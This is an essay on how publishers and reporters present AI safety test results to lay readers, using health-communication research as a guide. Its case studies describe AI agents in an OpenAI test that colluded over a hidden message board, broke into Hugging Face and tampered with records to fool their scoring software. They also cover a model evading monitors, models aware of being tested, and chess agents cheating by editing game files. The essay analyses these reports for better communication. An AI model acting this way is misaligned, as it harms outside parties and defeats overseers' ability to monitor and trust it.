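The first trial, with 231 people, used two heartburn drugs, one of which was much more effective. In the box group, 70% recognised this, compared with 8% of the control group, and 68% said they would choose the better drug, compared with 31%. The second trial, with 219 people, used two drugs that prevent heart attacks and strokes. With the box, 72% correctly stated how much one of them, a statin, reduced the risk in absolute terms. With the small print, only 9% did, and most of the others overestimated the benefit, often by a factor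 of ten or more.

These are better tests of understanding than the email study because the questions had right and wrong answers. But they covered only four advertisements, and about half the people invited did not complete the survey.

An AI summary can copy the layout of a drug facts box, with both rates side by side and a line on who or what was tested, but its numbers are harder for readers to apply to themselves. A drug trial has a defined population, such as adults with insomnia, so patients can ask whether they resemble the people in it. AI testers have no list of everything users will ask, so they write requests or pick difficult ones, and users can't read the result as their personal risk.

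Outcomes are also less clear in safety tests than in drug trials. A drug trial can count heart attacks, while a safety test usually counts replies that a marker judged unsafe, most of which would never hurt anyone. Unlike a condition such as insomnia, attackers change their methods in response to safeguards. A drug also stays the same for years, while Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2 after ten weeks.

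Medical researchers have tested ways to explain indirect measures to the public. For example, a drug may lower cholesterol without any proof that it prevents heart attacks. Schwartz and Woloshin (2011) asked 2,944 people to choose between a drug of that kind and one proven to prevent heart attacks. Among people given no explanation, 59% chose the proven drug, compared with 71% of those given a short note on the difference. A model card could include a similar note, such as "This test counts unsafe answers, not people harmed", but that note would need its own trial.

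### Which results reach the summary

A developer that runs many tests can mislead readers by choosing which ones to summarise. Suppose a new model is no safer than the last one, and the developer compares them on 40 tests. By chance, the new model will score higher on about 20. A summary that listed only six of those would contain correct numbers but wrongly suggest that the new model is safer.

Current summaries include bad news. OpenAI's fifth point is that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor and could sometimes escape detection when testers pushed it to. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports on its opening pages that the model refused malicious requests less often than the other models compared in one set of agent tests. Anthropic ran those tests without its usual extra safeguards.

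Caveats can be lost when part of a model card is published separately. OpenAI also published its card's seven points as a separate page, *Safety overview* (2026). Both versions report that in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the previous model. The card's next sentence directs readers to the limits of this evidence, including the model's awareness of being tested, but the separate page omits that sentence. OpenAI expanded the card's discussion of these limits six days after release, so it may have forgotten to update the page. But lay readers are more likely to open the short page than the card.

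A label can hide a mixed result. Samadi (2026), in *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim*, describes how OpenAI labeled GPT-4o's power to persuade people "Medium", although its voice conversations rated low and its written text only "marginally" crossed into medium. Using the higher rating is a reasonable precaution for a company deciding on safeguards, but a reader who saw only the label would be more worried than the evidence justified.

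A one-word error in a model card's summary can mislead readers. In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of its Mythos 5 card, which had described the risk from misalignment as "low" instead of "very low", the rating in the body of the card. In September, Anthropic raised its assessment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents in its cybersecurity tests. Anyone who compared the uncorrected June summary with the September one would have seen "low" both times and missed the change. The full reasoning is in a third document, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), where the limitations of the misalignment assessment begin on page 67.

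Sometimes the missing fact isn't in the appendix either. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) examines the card for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic reported that in 43% of the transcripts from one audit, the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice it made, but gave little indication of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, similarly complains that Anthropic didn't explain what score on the biology tests would have put the model in a higher risk category.

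Medical journals reduce selective reporting by asking researchers to register their main outcome before a trial starts. AI developers could publish the list of tests for the lay summary before they run them, and keep the same list from one model to the next. The summary should also include any other result that got clearly worse since the previous model, and put each number's main caveat next to it.

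### One finding in five lines

Suppose someone is deciding whether to let GPT-6 Astra read their email. They need to know how well it resists prompt injection. OpenAI's overview describes the model as "significantly more robust" to this than its predecessor. The body of the card reports that robustness rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, measured as "defender success rate averaged per defender query". An entry for lay readers could be:

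1. What OpenAI tested: whether instructions hidden in material such as web pages could make GPT-6 Astra do something its user hadn't asked for. Published September 2026.
2. Result: about 2 in every 1,000 attempts worked.
3. Comparison: about 38 in every 1,000 worked on an earlier model.
4. How sure: OpenAI ran the test itself and had trained the model against similar attacks. New kinds of attack may work more often.
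5. What it doesn't show: how likely this is to happen to you. Attackers can try many times, and a single success could expose private messages.

The entry keeps both rates but gives them as failure rates instead of success rates, which makes the roughly 18-fold drop in successful attacks easier to see. It omits the decimals because they suggest more precision than this kind of test can offer. It also replaces "defender query" with "attempt", which is close enough for this purpose.

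The entry leaves out the name of OpenAI's attack software and a second result, 99.99%, for users who try to override a developer's instructions. That result matters to companies building products on the model, but not to someone worried about their inbox. The outside test that OpenAI arranged with Gray Swan should have its own entry, because a different attacker is a better check on what the model learned in training.

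The text beside the result doesn't give the number of attempts or a confidence interval, so OpenAI would have to add those to the second line. If the entry had to be shorter, the comparison should be cut first. The fourth line should stay, even though a marketing department would probably want to cut it, because without it readers could take "2 in every 1,000" as a promise about attacks that nobody has tried yet.

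## Telling the press

Few reporters have time to read a 200-page system card before a deadline, so most stories about a safety test start from something shorter that the publisher wrote, such as a press release, launch post or social media thread. Research on health news suggests that when a story exaggerates, the exaggeration is often already in the press release, though people tend to blame the journalist.

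### Where exaggeration enters

In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) compared 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011 with the journal articles behind them and the 668 news stories that followed. They looked for advice more direct than the article's, causal claims based only on correlation, and conclusions about people drawn from research on animals or cells.

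| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases that had it | News stories that had it when the release did | News stories that had it when the release didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause from correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| People from animals or cells | 36% | 86% | 10% |

In the last row, stories were about 9 times as likely to exaggerate when the release did. The researchers also gave this result as an odds ratio of 56, which many lay readers would take to mean "56 times as likely".

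These figures don't prove that the releases caused the exaggeration in the news, because something in a journal article could have led the press officer and the reporter to exaggerate independently. But reporters are known to rely heavily on press releases for science news, so the releases probably explain much of the pattern. Scientists share the blame with press officers, since they help draft most releases and approve them.

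A press officer may exaggerate hoping for more coverage. In this sample, 59% of releases with exaggerated advice led to at least one story, compared with 52% of the others. The gap was also 7 percentage points for each of the other two kinds of exaggeration. Chance could explain all three gaps, though the sample was too small to rule out a real advantage of 20 points.

Press offices may have become more careful after these results came out. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* reports that 28% of releases about correlational studies overstated causation in 2014 (range 16% to 45%), compared with 13% in 2015 (range 6% to 25%). Both estimates are rough, and something other than the results could have caused the fall.

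### A trial of more cautious press releases

Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, ran a randomised trial to find out whether changing a press release changes the news. Nine British press offices sent them 312 health releases shortly before issuing them. The researchers assigned each release at random to one of four groups:

- For one group, they suggested a headline and main claim that matched the evidence, such as "may increase cancer risk" for a study that had only observed people.
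- For another, they suggested a sentence on whether the study could show cause and effect.
- A third group got both suggestions.
- The control group got a harmless change of wording, such as "drink" for "beverage".

The press offices could reject the suggestions. They accepted about 60% of the main claims and caveats but only 41% of the headlines. The researchers then analysed 2,257 news items in two ways, by comparing the groups as assigned and by comparing releases according to their final content.

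| News items in which | Groups as assigned: with and without the suggestion | Releases as issued: with and without the careful wording |
|---|---|---|
| The headline matched the evidence | 56% and 52% | 60% and 32% |
| The main claim matched the evidence | 62% and 60% | 67% and 39% |
| A statement about cause appeared | 15% and 10% | 20% and under 1% |

Only the middle column compares the groups as they were randomly assigned, so only that column can show causation. Of its three differences, only the 4-point improvement in headlines is unlikely to be due to chance. The differences in the right-hand column are much larger, but press offices that write carefully may also choose different studies or deal with more careful reporters.

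The trial was unlikely to find a large effect because many press offices were already writing cautiously. Among releases on observational studies, 82% of main claims matched the evidence in the groups that got no suggestions about those claims, compared with 91% in the groups that did.

Caution didn't seem to reduce coverage. With or without the suggested headlines and claims, 55% of releases made the news. When caveats were suggested, 53% made the news, compared with 56% when they weren't, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

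Even when a press release included a caveat about cause, about four in five news stories dropped it. Reporters may not use a caveat that appears further down, so a condition that readers need, such as "in a staged test", belongs in the headline and main claim.

### What caveats and headlines do to readers

Bott, Bratton and colleagues (2019), in *Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest*, gave people news reports with and without caveats such as "Further research is needed to validate the results". In three experiments, readers thought the researchers were more cautious when the report had a caveat, but found it just as interesting and easy to understand. This may reassure reporters who may worry that caveats bore people. The experimenters decided which reports had caveats, so the caveats caused the change in perceived caution. The experiments didn't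 measure whether readers understood what the researchers were being cautious about.

An analysis of more than 2 million posts on Twitter, now X, found that people shared scientific findings less often when the wording was more uncertain, and an experiment found the same pattern. A caveat may therefore reach everyone who opens an article but fewer of the people who see the finding in shared posts.

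A caveat in the text may not undo a misleading headline. Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2014) gave people accurate articles under headlines that either fitted the main point or emphasised a minor one. One article reported that burglaries had risen by 0.2% in a year but fallen by 10% over a decade, so a headline about rising burglary was correct but misleading. Misleading headlines made people remember factual articles less well and draw worse conclusions from opinion pieces. The researchers argue that a headline affects how people read the text and that readers then struggle to correct their first impression.

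A second experiment by the same researchers paired a story with a photograph of one of the people in it. The headline affected what readers thought of that face even when the headline was about somebody else. News sites should be careful with pictures too, since a story about an attack on a company often carries the victim's logo.

Sub-editors, not reporters, usually write headlines, and they may never see the press release. The press officers interviewed for *UK science press officers, professional vision and the generation of expectations* wanted caveats included but did not necessarily mind where, although journalists doubt that many people read to the end. The press officers also saw quotations as a place for opinion and elaboration, but readers may not distinguish a quotation from the facts around it. In NIST's release on DeepSeek, for example, a politician's quotation stretched a finding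 about one developer to all foreign AI.

### From health news to AI

The health studies are a reasonable guide to how wording passes from press releases into news stories. Adams and colleagues found similar patterns for strong and weak kinds of evidence, and they expect their results to apply to other caveats, though nobody has confirmed this. AI reporters also work quickly from documents that publishers prepare, and the ratios in the DeepSeek release reached the news much as exaggerated health claims do.

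The studies are a weaker guide to what publishers will agree to. Universities compete for attention, but they rarely sell what they have tested. An AI company may gain customers if its model sounds safe or powerful, and a campaign may gain supporters if the model sounds dangerous. The press offices in the trial had volunteered and were already becoming more careful, so a marketing department might reject many more of the suggestions.

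Health researchers also had a journal article to compare each press release with. In AI, the same company often runs the test and writes both the technical report and the announcement, so exaggeration can be in the technical report itself. Because the health studies looked only for overstatement, they don't show how often news coverage spreads false reassurance.

The finding on coverage probably matters less for the largest developers, since journalists will report a serious incident at OpenAI even if the press release is dull. A small evaluator has more reason to worry that caution will reduce its coverage.

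### METR's Hugging Face report and its headlines

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could break into software. The company meant to keep the agents apart, but some found a way to exchange messages, and many of those broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then let two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reported that roughly 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the test's scoring software worked, not stealing the answers.

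For a month, the public had read a different explanation. In its first account, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models broke in "to obtain test solutions". Three days later, in *To ace a hacking test, AI broke out*, Toohey (2026) told readers of the blog Boing Boing that two models had escaped to steal the answer key. Toohey was simplifying OpenAI's own explanation. OpenAI had called its findings preliminary, but in a different paragraph from its explanation of the motive, which it introduced with "All evidence suggests".

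The agents already had a way to produce the answers. They wrongly believed that the scoring software would also check how they had got them, and they wanted to fool it. Forlini (2026) explained this in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* on the day the report came out. In Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*, the columnist admitted having repeated the answer-key story since July, which held that the agents wanted to steal the answers. The correction matters to lay readers because stealing answers is ordinary cheating, whereas an agent that studies how to fool the software scoring it might do the same to software that checks its work elsewhere.

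Some outlets also mixed up the numbers. The summary of InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reported that 700 agents found a way to communicate, but the correct number was about 1,200. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) had both figures right but reported that the attack lasted six days, when it ran from 11 to 13 July. The six days may have come from the period under investigation, 7 to 13 July, or from the time the investigators spent at OpenAI.

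*The Hugging Face Incident*, a website that retells the story for a general audience, states in large type that 1,200 agents "broke out". The number is METR's count of agents that used the message board, which they could do without breaking out. The site also states that 3 agents considered warning humans. According to its notes, 3 is the number of quotations its makers have, while Platformer reports that METR's search found three to six cases.

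Satter and Seetharaman's story for Reuters said the agents "in many cases tried to cover their tracks", and University of Hong Kong's *Investigators say hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) put a similar phrase in its headline. Most readers would imagine agents hiding from people. In the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents' stated reason for tampering with records was always to trick the scoring software. At least 20% of the agents they examined showed clear interest in such tampering, and about 7% managed some of it, mostly in small tests. The Reuters story gave the 20% figure further down. "Tried to hide cheating from the test's scoring software" would be longer but much clearer.

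Earlier coverage contained false reassurance too. A July subheading in Fortune (2026) read "The AI didn't know it was hacking". In *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward objected to headlines calling the agent "rogue", arguing that it had only cheated at a task it had been given. The word does suggest rebellion, but METR later found that agents recognised the attack as outside their task and unethical, and joined anyway. "Broke into Hugging Face without anyone telling them to" avoids both the suggestion of rebellion and the false reassurance.

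Even the correct figure of 700 can produce three very different percentages:

| 700 or so agents, as a share of | Percentage | What a reader might wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|
| The tens of thousands that OpenAI started | At most about 3.5% | Nearly all the agents refused |
| The roughly 1,200 that used the message board | About 58% | An AI agent is more likely than not to join a crime |
| The 533 on the board well before the attack, counting only those that joined | Over 90% | Almost any AI agent would join |

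The first percentage assumes that "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000. It is low mainly because most agents never found the board, so they had no attack to join or refuse. The other two percentages almost entirely describe one research model, which OpenAI didn't intend to release. About 5% of the agents involved ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with some of its usual safeguards turned off.

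SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* shows that a news article can include most of this. Its headline gives the correct number of agents for the activity it describes, and the article explains the motive, the models and the missing safeguards. It also reports that the investigators relied on AI tools to analyse the records. Those tools ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the attack, and Wijk and colleagues couldn't rule out that the model had misled them.

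Platformer quoted a personal essay, not METR's report, in which Cotra wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Cotra was comparing the incident with an imagined catastrophe, but a hurried headline writer could easily turn the phrase into a 50% chance of takeover and attribute it to METR.

### Alarm and reassurance as marketing

Critics called Anthropic's blackmail results "spin" in 2025, and OpenAI faced a similar charge within days of its July statement. Willison (2026) linked to a commentary by Martin Alderson, who asked in its title whether this was the first known runaway agent or "a very bad marketing stunt". Such charges assume that alarm helps a company sell its models.

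OpenAI's statement gives the charge some support. In it, the company described "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities", encouraged security teams to apply for access to the models, and credited its own security team with discovering the unusual activity internally. OpenAI didn't disclose until August that it had been unaware of the breach for about a week, as Forlini reported. By then Hugging Face had already announced the break-in. Readers of the July statement therefore learned more about the models' strength than about the company's failure to watch them. Marketing could explain that choice, but so could legal caution or an unfinished investigation.

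None of this suggests that OpenAI staged the attack. The blog post *Hugging Face Publishes a Technical Writeup of the OpenAI Autonomous Exploit* replies to sceptics that Hugging Face had published plenty of evidence of its own. Hugging Face's chief executive did use the incident to argue for open AI development, which is the company's business, but that interest gives it no obvious reason to help OpenAI fake a break-in. The disclosure also hurt OpenAI, which accepted slower research while it tightened its controls and had to answer to alarmed lawmakers.

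According to Platformer, some investors instead see the companies' calls for a slowdown as an attempt at regulatory capture, meaning rules that would protect the leading companies from competition. The columnist, who favours taking the calls seriously, disclosed having a fiancé who works at Anthropic. The disclosure helps readers weigh the columnist's opinion, and reporters could likewise ask investors to disclose any shares they own in AI companies.

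Reassuring disclosures can also be marketing. OpenAI titled its July statement "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation", which left out that OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face. A week later the company added that "no models planned for upcoming release" had taken part in exploiting Hugging Face. Anyone reading only that line might conclude that no public model was involved, but the original statement had named GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

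OpenAI could fairly reply that most of the agents did run a research model that customers couldn't use, and that leaving this out would cause false alarm. The update would have been fairer if it had added, in the same sentence, that a smaller number ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

Independent investigators have interests too. METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. OpenAI set the dates under investigation and could remove non-public information from the report. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They also admit that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in affected some of their decisions about the text, but they stand by their findings. Few publishers are this open about the pressures on them. A news story could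 give the main point in one sentence: "OpenAI did not pay for the investigation but could remove confidential details."

A publisher's motive gives a reporter good reason to check a claim, but it can't show whether the claim is true. The best check is evidence from someone with a different interest, such as Hugging Face's account in this case.

### A procedure for the publisher

The same four steps work for good news and bad. The sample lines show how a press release about METR's report could have read.

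1. Write the headline sentence first, and make sure it is accurate by itself. It should include the condition or motive that most changes the meaning: "About 700 AI agents in an OpenAI test joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how to fool the test's scoring software."
2. Put the main caveat beside the number: "About 1,200 agents used a shared message board, out of tens of thousands in the tests. These are estimates, because AI tools did much of the analysis."
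3. Add one line on what the result doesn't show: "The investigation did not examine whether AI agents behave this way elsewhere, or what happened inside OpenAI's systems after 13 July."
4. Name a contact who worked on the test and can check facts before a reporter's deadline. The contact should offer to check headlines as well as numbers, but shouldn't ask to approve the story.

It also helps to supply a headline of about ten words, such as "AI agents hacked company to learn how to fool test," because a sub-editor will have to shorten the long one. Quotations, including the chief executive's, need the same checks against the evidence as the rest of the release.

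The investigators' own summary shows that step 1 is practical. Greenblatt (2026) reposted their social media thread under the report's title. The thread's opening lines explain that the agents had a cheat and were trying to get the scoring software to accept it, so a reporter who read only those lines would have got the motive right.

### Questions for the reporter

Before printing a percentage from a safety test, a reporter should be able to answer these questions:

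- Out of every 100 what? If the press office can't finish that sentence, the figure isn't ready to print.
- Who chose the cases, and were they meant to be difficult?
- Which safeguards were off?
- Can readers use the model that was tested, or was it a research version?
- How many cases were there, and how far could chance have moved the result?
- Who did the counting, who paid, and who could change the text?
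- Which report does the finding come from? Two came out on the same day about Hugging Face, and METR didn't investigate the later break-ins at OpenAI. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026) got this right by naming the source in its headline.
- What would somebody who saw only the headline believe? A colleague who hasn't read the story can answer this in a minute.

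The answers should also include the caveat. Nieman Reports' *Why Every Science Story Needs The Right Kind of Caveats* criticises stock phrases such as "this research has not been peer reviewed", which can leave a result sounding more certain than it is. A specific caveat, such as "The testers had switched off the usual safeguards", is more useful to readers.

Platformer's column on Hugging Face also included a short item that shows why the first question matters. It reported that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, "encouraged delusions in 82% of chats". The item had already explained that Transluce, the lab behind the study, tested chatbots on simulated users in distress. But anyone who saw only the sentence with the 82% figure, in a screenshot for example, would think the model had fed delusions in four out of five ordinary conversations.

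A reporter would need to ask Transluce whether the 82% covers all the simulated users or only some of them. If it covers only those who expressed delusions, the sentence could read: "When simulated users expressed delusions, GPT-4o encouraged the delusions in 82% of conversations, compared with about 6% for the newer GPT-5.6 Sol."

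## Testing what readers understood and correcting errors

A colleague may catch an obvious problem in a draft headline, but can't show how many other readers will misunderstand the headline. To find out, the publisher can run a comprehension test, giving the draft to people like its intended readers and asking them factual questions about it. American drug companies already do this with the labels of nonprescription medicines, where a misunderstanding can injure someone.

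### How drug companies test a label

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can require a company to test whether shoppers understand a drug's label and can apply it to an imagined situation. FDA's *Label Comprehension Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2010) advises companies to first pick the messages that would do the most harm if people misunderstood them, such as who must not take the drug. The company then sets a pass level for each message before the study starts, so nobody can lower it after seeing the answers.

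The study should be open to anyone who might use the drug, with few exclusions, and its recruitment advertisements shouldn't give any information about the product. It should include enough people with low literacy for researchers to analyse their answers separately. American rules require labels that ordinary people can understand, "including individuals of low comprehension", because a shopper may have no doctor or pharmacist to explain the label. Companies should check participants' literacy with a short test, since years of schooling are a poor guide.

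Asking people whether they understood doesn't work. Noor, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *Nutrition Label Literacy, Socio-Demographic Correlates, and Perceived Barriers Among Adult Consumers*, tested 400 grocery shoppers in Islamabad on a biscuit label. Just over half said they were confident at reading labels, yet 73.4% of the confident shoppers had limited or marginal scores. The 21-person dashboard study relied on this kind of self-rating. About two-thirds of the shoppers could identify an allergen, but only 15% could calculate the sodium as a percentage of the daily limit. Publishers of safety metrics should therefore do the arithmetic for their readers.

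The FDA recommends asking questions about imagined people, such as whether John, who has diabetes, can take the drug. The interviewer also asks why, because someone who guesses has a 50% chance of being right. The FDA warns against multiple-choice options such as "talk to a doctor", which people pick because it sounds responsible. In a test about AI, people would pick "more research is needed" for the same reason.

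The FDA ran its own large study of a label for naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses. According to RTI International, which worked on the study, the researchers first interviewed people about a draft label, then tested a revised label and the study questions on a second group before the main study. The main study included 710 people, among them opioid users and their friends and families, and the FDA classed 237 as having low literacy. In an interview with RAPS, an association for regulatory specialists, an FDA official described asking participants to imagine using the product on a friend and to "talk out loud" about what they would do.

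*Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* reports that 98.2% of participants understood that they should give the first dose and 90.3% that they should call the emergency services immediately. Only 81.1% got the whole sequence right, from checking the person to making the call, which separate questions about each step would not have shown.

A label may not change what people do, even if everyone understands it. *The Effectiveness of Nonprescription Drug Labels in the United States* notes that people may follow a label less well than comprehension studies suggest, partly because using a drug correctly requires combining several facts. The FDA therefore often asks for a separate study of how people use the product. Likewise, a comprehension test for a safety metric can show whether parents understood a result, but not whether they will supervise their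 children more closely.

### A test for Tern 3

Suppose the company behind Tern 3, the invented chatbot, wants to test this text:

"In March 2026, skilled testers tried to trick the chatbot Tern 3 into helping with fraud. It helped in 60 of 500 attempts, compared with 90 of 500 for the older Tern 2. Allowing for chance, the true rate for such attacks could be anywhere from 9% to 15%. When testers asked plainly, Tern 3 helped with 1 of 50 requests. The test doesn't measure how often fraudsters succeed in everyday use."

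An interviewer could ask these five questions, each followed by "Why do you say that?"

| Question | Correct answer | Answer that reveals false alarm | Answer that reveals false reassurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| What were the testers trying to find out? | Whether tricks could get Tern 3 to help with fraud | "Whether Tern 3 cheats its customers" | "Whether Tern 3 is safe to use" |
| It helped 60 times out of 500. What were the 500? | Deliberate attempts to trick it | "Ordinary conversations" | "Every fraudster who has ever tried it" |
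| Maria wants the version that resists these tricks better. Which should she choose? | Tern 3, though some tricks still work | "Tern 2, because Tern 3 failed 60 times" | "Tern 3, because it has fixed the problem" |
| Another team tries 500 similar attacks on the same version, and 70 work. What should Maria conclude? | The difference could be chance | "Tern 3 is getting worse" | "The second team is wrong, because the rate is 12%" |
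| How often do fraudsters get help from Tern 3 in everyday use? | The test doesn't show that | "One time in eight" | "Almost never, because it refused 49 of 50 plain requests" |

Readers should be able to look back at the text while they answer, because the test is meant to measure understanding, not memory. The company should decide in advance which answers count as correct. It should also count answers that overstate the risk separately from those that understate it, because the two errors need different fixes. If readers answer "one time in eight" to the last question, the text may need a clearer description of the attacks. If they answer "almost never", the result for plain requests may be too prominent.

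Participants should include people who have never used a chatbot and people with weak reading or number skills. The company's own customers would probably find the text easier than the public would.

### How many correct answers are enough

Suppose a company sets a pass level of 85%, and 90 of 100 people answer a question correctly. Another 100 people might do worse, so the FDA's guidance counts a message as understood only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is above the pass level.

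The simple formula for a confidence interval is less accurate when a rate is close to 100%. A better one, known as the Wilson interval, is:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is 0.9, n is 100 and z is 1.96, the value for a 95% interval. The result is:

(0.9192 ± 0.0619) ÷ 1.0384 ≈ 0.83 to 0.94

The share of all such readers who would answer correctly could be as low as 83%, so the test hasn't shown whether the text reaches 85%. If 270 of 300 people had answered correctly, the range would have been about 86% to 93%, and the text would have passed. A company that expects 90% of readers to answer correctly would need about 360 participants to have an 80% chance of passing.

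According to FDA (2023), companies typically set the pass level for critical messages at 90%. The document uses a 90% confidence interval, which is slightly easier to pass than the 95% interval the guidance recommends. With 90 correct answers out of 100, the lower end of the 90% interval would be 84%, which is still below the pass level.

Regulators sometimes accept a label that falls short of the pass level. *Label comprehension study for a proposed over-the-counter progestin-only pill* (Grindlay, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) tested the label of Opill, a contraceptive, on 703 people. Nine of the 14 most important messages reached the 90% level. For the other five, at least 85% of participants answered correctly, and the lower ends of the ranges were all above 82%. The FDA considered this study along with other research and approved the pill for sale without a prescription. A near miss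 can be acceptable, but the publisher should report it as a miss and explain the decision to publish anyway.

Even if most readers answer each question correctly, many may still hold at least one mistaken belief. If 90% of readers answered each of the five Tern 3 questions correctly, and their errors were independent, only 59% would get all five right (0.9⁵). The company should report that share too. As with safety grades, an average of the five scores could hide the worst one.

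### Comparing two wordings

If a text fails, the company can rewrite it and test the old and new versions at the same time. A computer assigns each participant to one version at random, so the two groups differ only by chance. Testing the old text one week and the new one the next would be less reliable, because a news story about chatbots in between could affect the second group's answers.

Each person should normally see only one version of a message, since the questions about one would help them understand the other. Researchers can show the same person both original and revised wording if they use several different messages. *Development of Comprehensible Prescription Label Instructions* describes a Dutch study in which 158 patients each read three existing medicine instructions and three improved ones.

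Suppose 100 people read "Fraud safeguards: 12% failure rate" and another 100 read "Skilled testers tried 500 times to trick Tern 3 into helping with fraud, and 60 attempts worked." Then 58 people in the first group and 84 in the second correctly say what the result counts. The difference is 26 percentage points, and the margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.58 × 0.42 ÷ 100 + 0.84 × 0.16 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.12

The new wording is better by between 14 and 38 points, though it hasn't yet passed the 85% level. If the scores had been 80 and 84, the range would have run from 7 points worse to 15 points better, and the company couldn't have known which wording to use.

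The comparison should also show which mistakes each wording causes. "Tern 3 resists 88% of fraud attacks" might alarm fewer people than "12% failure rate" but lead more people to think that fraud is no longer a problem.

### The chess figures that changed

Careful testing before publication won't prevent every correction, because the result itself may change. Palisade Research, an AI safety group, asked AI models to win at chess against Stockfish, a program far too strong for them. Some tried to cheat, for example by editing the file that stored the pieces' positions.

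The Decoder's early account, *OpenAI's o1-preview model manipulates game files to force a win against Stockfish*, reported that o1-preview had cheated in "all five test runs". In February 2025, TIME reported on the fuller study, in which o1-preview tried to cheat 37% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 11%. Only o1-preview successfully hacked the game, in 6% of trials. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) gives figures from the third version of Palisade's paper, dated 27 August 2025.

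| Model | February 2025 | Third version |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | Tried to cheat in 37% of runs | Tried in 36% of 123 runs |
| o3 | Not tested | Cheated in 88% of runs |
| o1 and o3-mini | Never tried | Never tried, but technical failures make this hard to interpret |

The biggest drop in o1-preview's rate came before February. If its true rate had been 37% all along, the chance of it cheating in all five of five runs would have been less than 1%. Dmitrii Volkov, who led the study, told TIME that preliminary tests had found higher rates and that OpenAI might have tightened the model's safeguards. Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, called the figures approximate because developers often change their models without telling users.

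The change from 37% to 36% hardly matters. With 123 runs, chance could move the rate by 8 or 9 percentage points, and the people or programs judging the runs disagreed on up to a quarter of them. The revised result for o1 and o3-mini is more important. TIME reported that these models "did not hack at all" and that OpenAI might have tightened their safeguards further. According to Ward, an unusual number of their runs failed for technical reasons, so the models may never have got far enough to try hacking. Readers of the February story could have been falsely reassured about both models.

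The older figures remain in the articles that first printed them. TIME still gave 37% in November 2025, as did Popular Science's *AI tries to cheat at chess when it's losing* in August 2026. The Decoder's article still had "all five test runs" in September 2026, with no note about the later results. Reporters can't be expected to update every story when a paper changes, and 37% was a fair account of the study in February. But "all five" is now badly misleading, and a one-line note would fix it.

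### Why corrected claims persist

People often keep relying on a claim after reading and accepting a correction. Johnson and Seifert (1994) gave people a series of messages about a warehouse fire. An early message mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a closet, but according to a later one the closet had been empty. Many people still blamed the paint and gas, though fewer did if they also read about another possible cause, such as arson. One explanation is that people remember an event as a story, and they keep using the old claim when a correction removes part of the story without replacing it.

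*A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants. False information still had a small effect, on average, after it was corrected. Corrections worked better when they were coherent, fitted the audience's worldview and came from the source of the original claim. They worked less well when people had seen the claim repeatedly or thought it came from a credible source. Both conditions are a problem for safety metrics, which often come from respected institutes and spread through many news stories.

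Chan and Albarracin (2025), replying to a critique of their earlier analysis of science misinformation, report that corrections reduced belief in false claims by 0.39 standard deviations. This means the average person who saw a correction believed the claim less strongly than about 65% of people who didn't see one. Detailed corrections worked better than brief ones, and politically divisive topics were harder to correct.

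Other researchers misread this analysis because of a composite score. Chan and Albarracin had subtracted the amount of belief that survived correction from the amount that corrections removed, so a score of zero meant that the two were equal. The score was 0.19, too close to zero to rule out chance, and some readers took this to mean that corrections don't work. The critics found this misreading in 18 of 52 papers that cited the analysis, while Chan and Albarracin accept only six. Even six is a lot for an audience of specialists, and printing the 0.39 next to the combined score would probably have prevented some of these misreadings.

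A newspaper that had printed "Tern chatbot helps fraudsters one time in eight" could publish this correction:

"Our June headline gave the wrong impression. The 'one in eight' figure came from a test in which skilled testers made 500 attempts to trick Tern 3 into helping with fraud, and 60 worked. The test didn't measure how often fraudsters succeed in everyday use, and that rate could be higher or lower."

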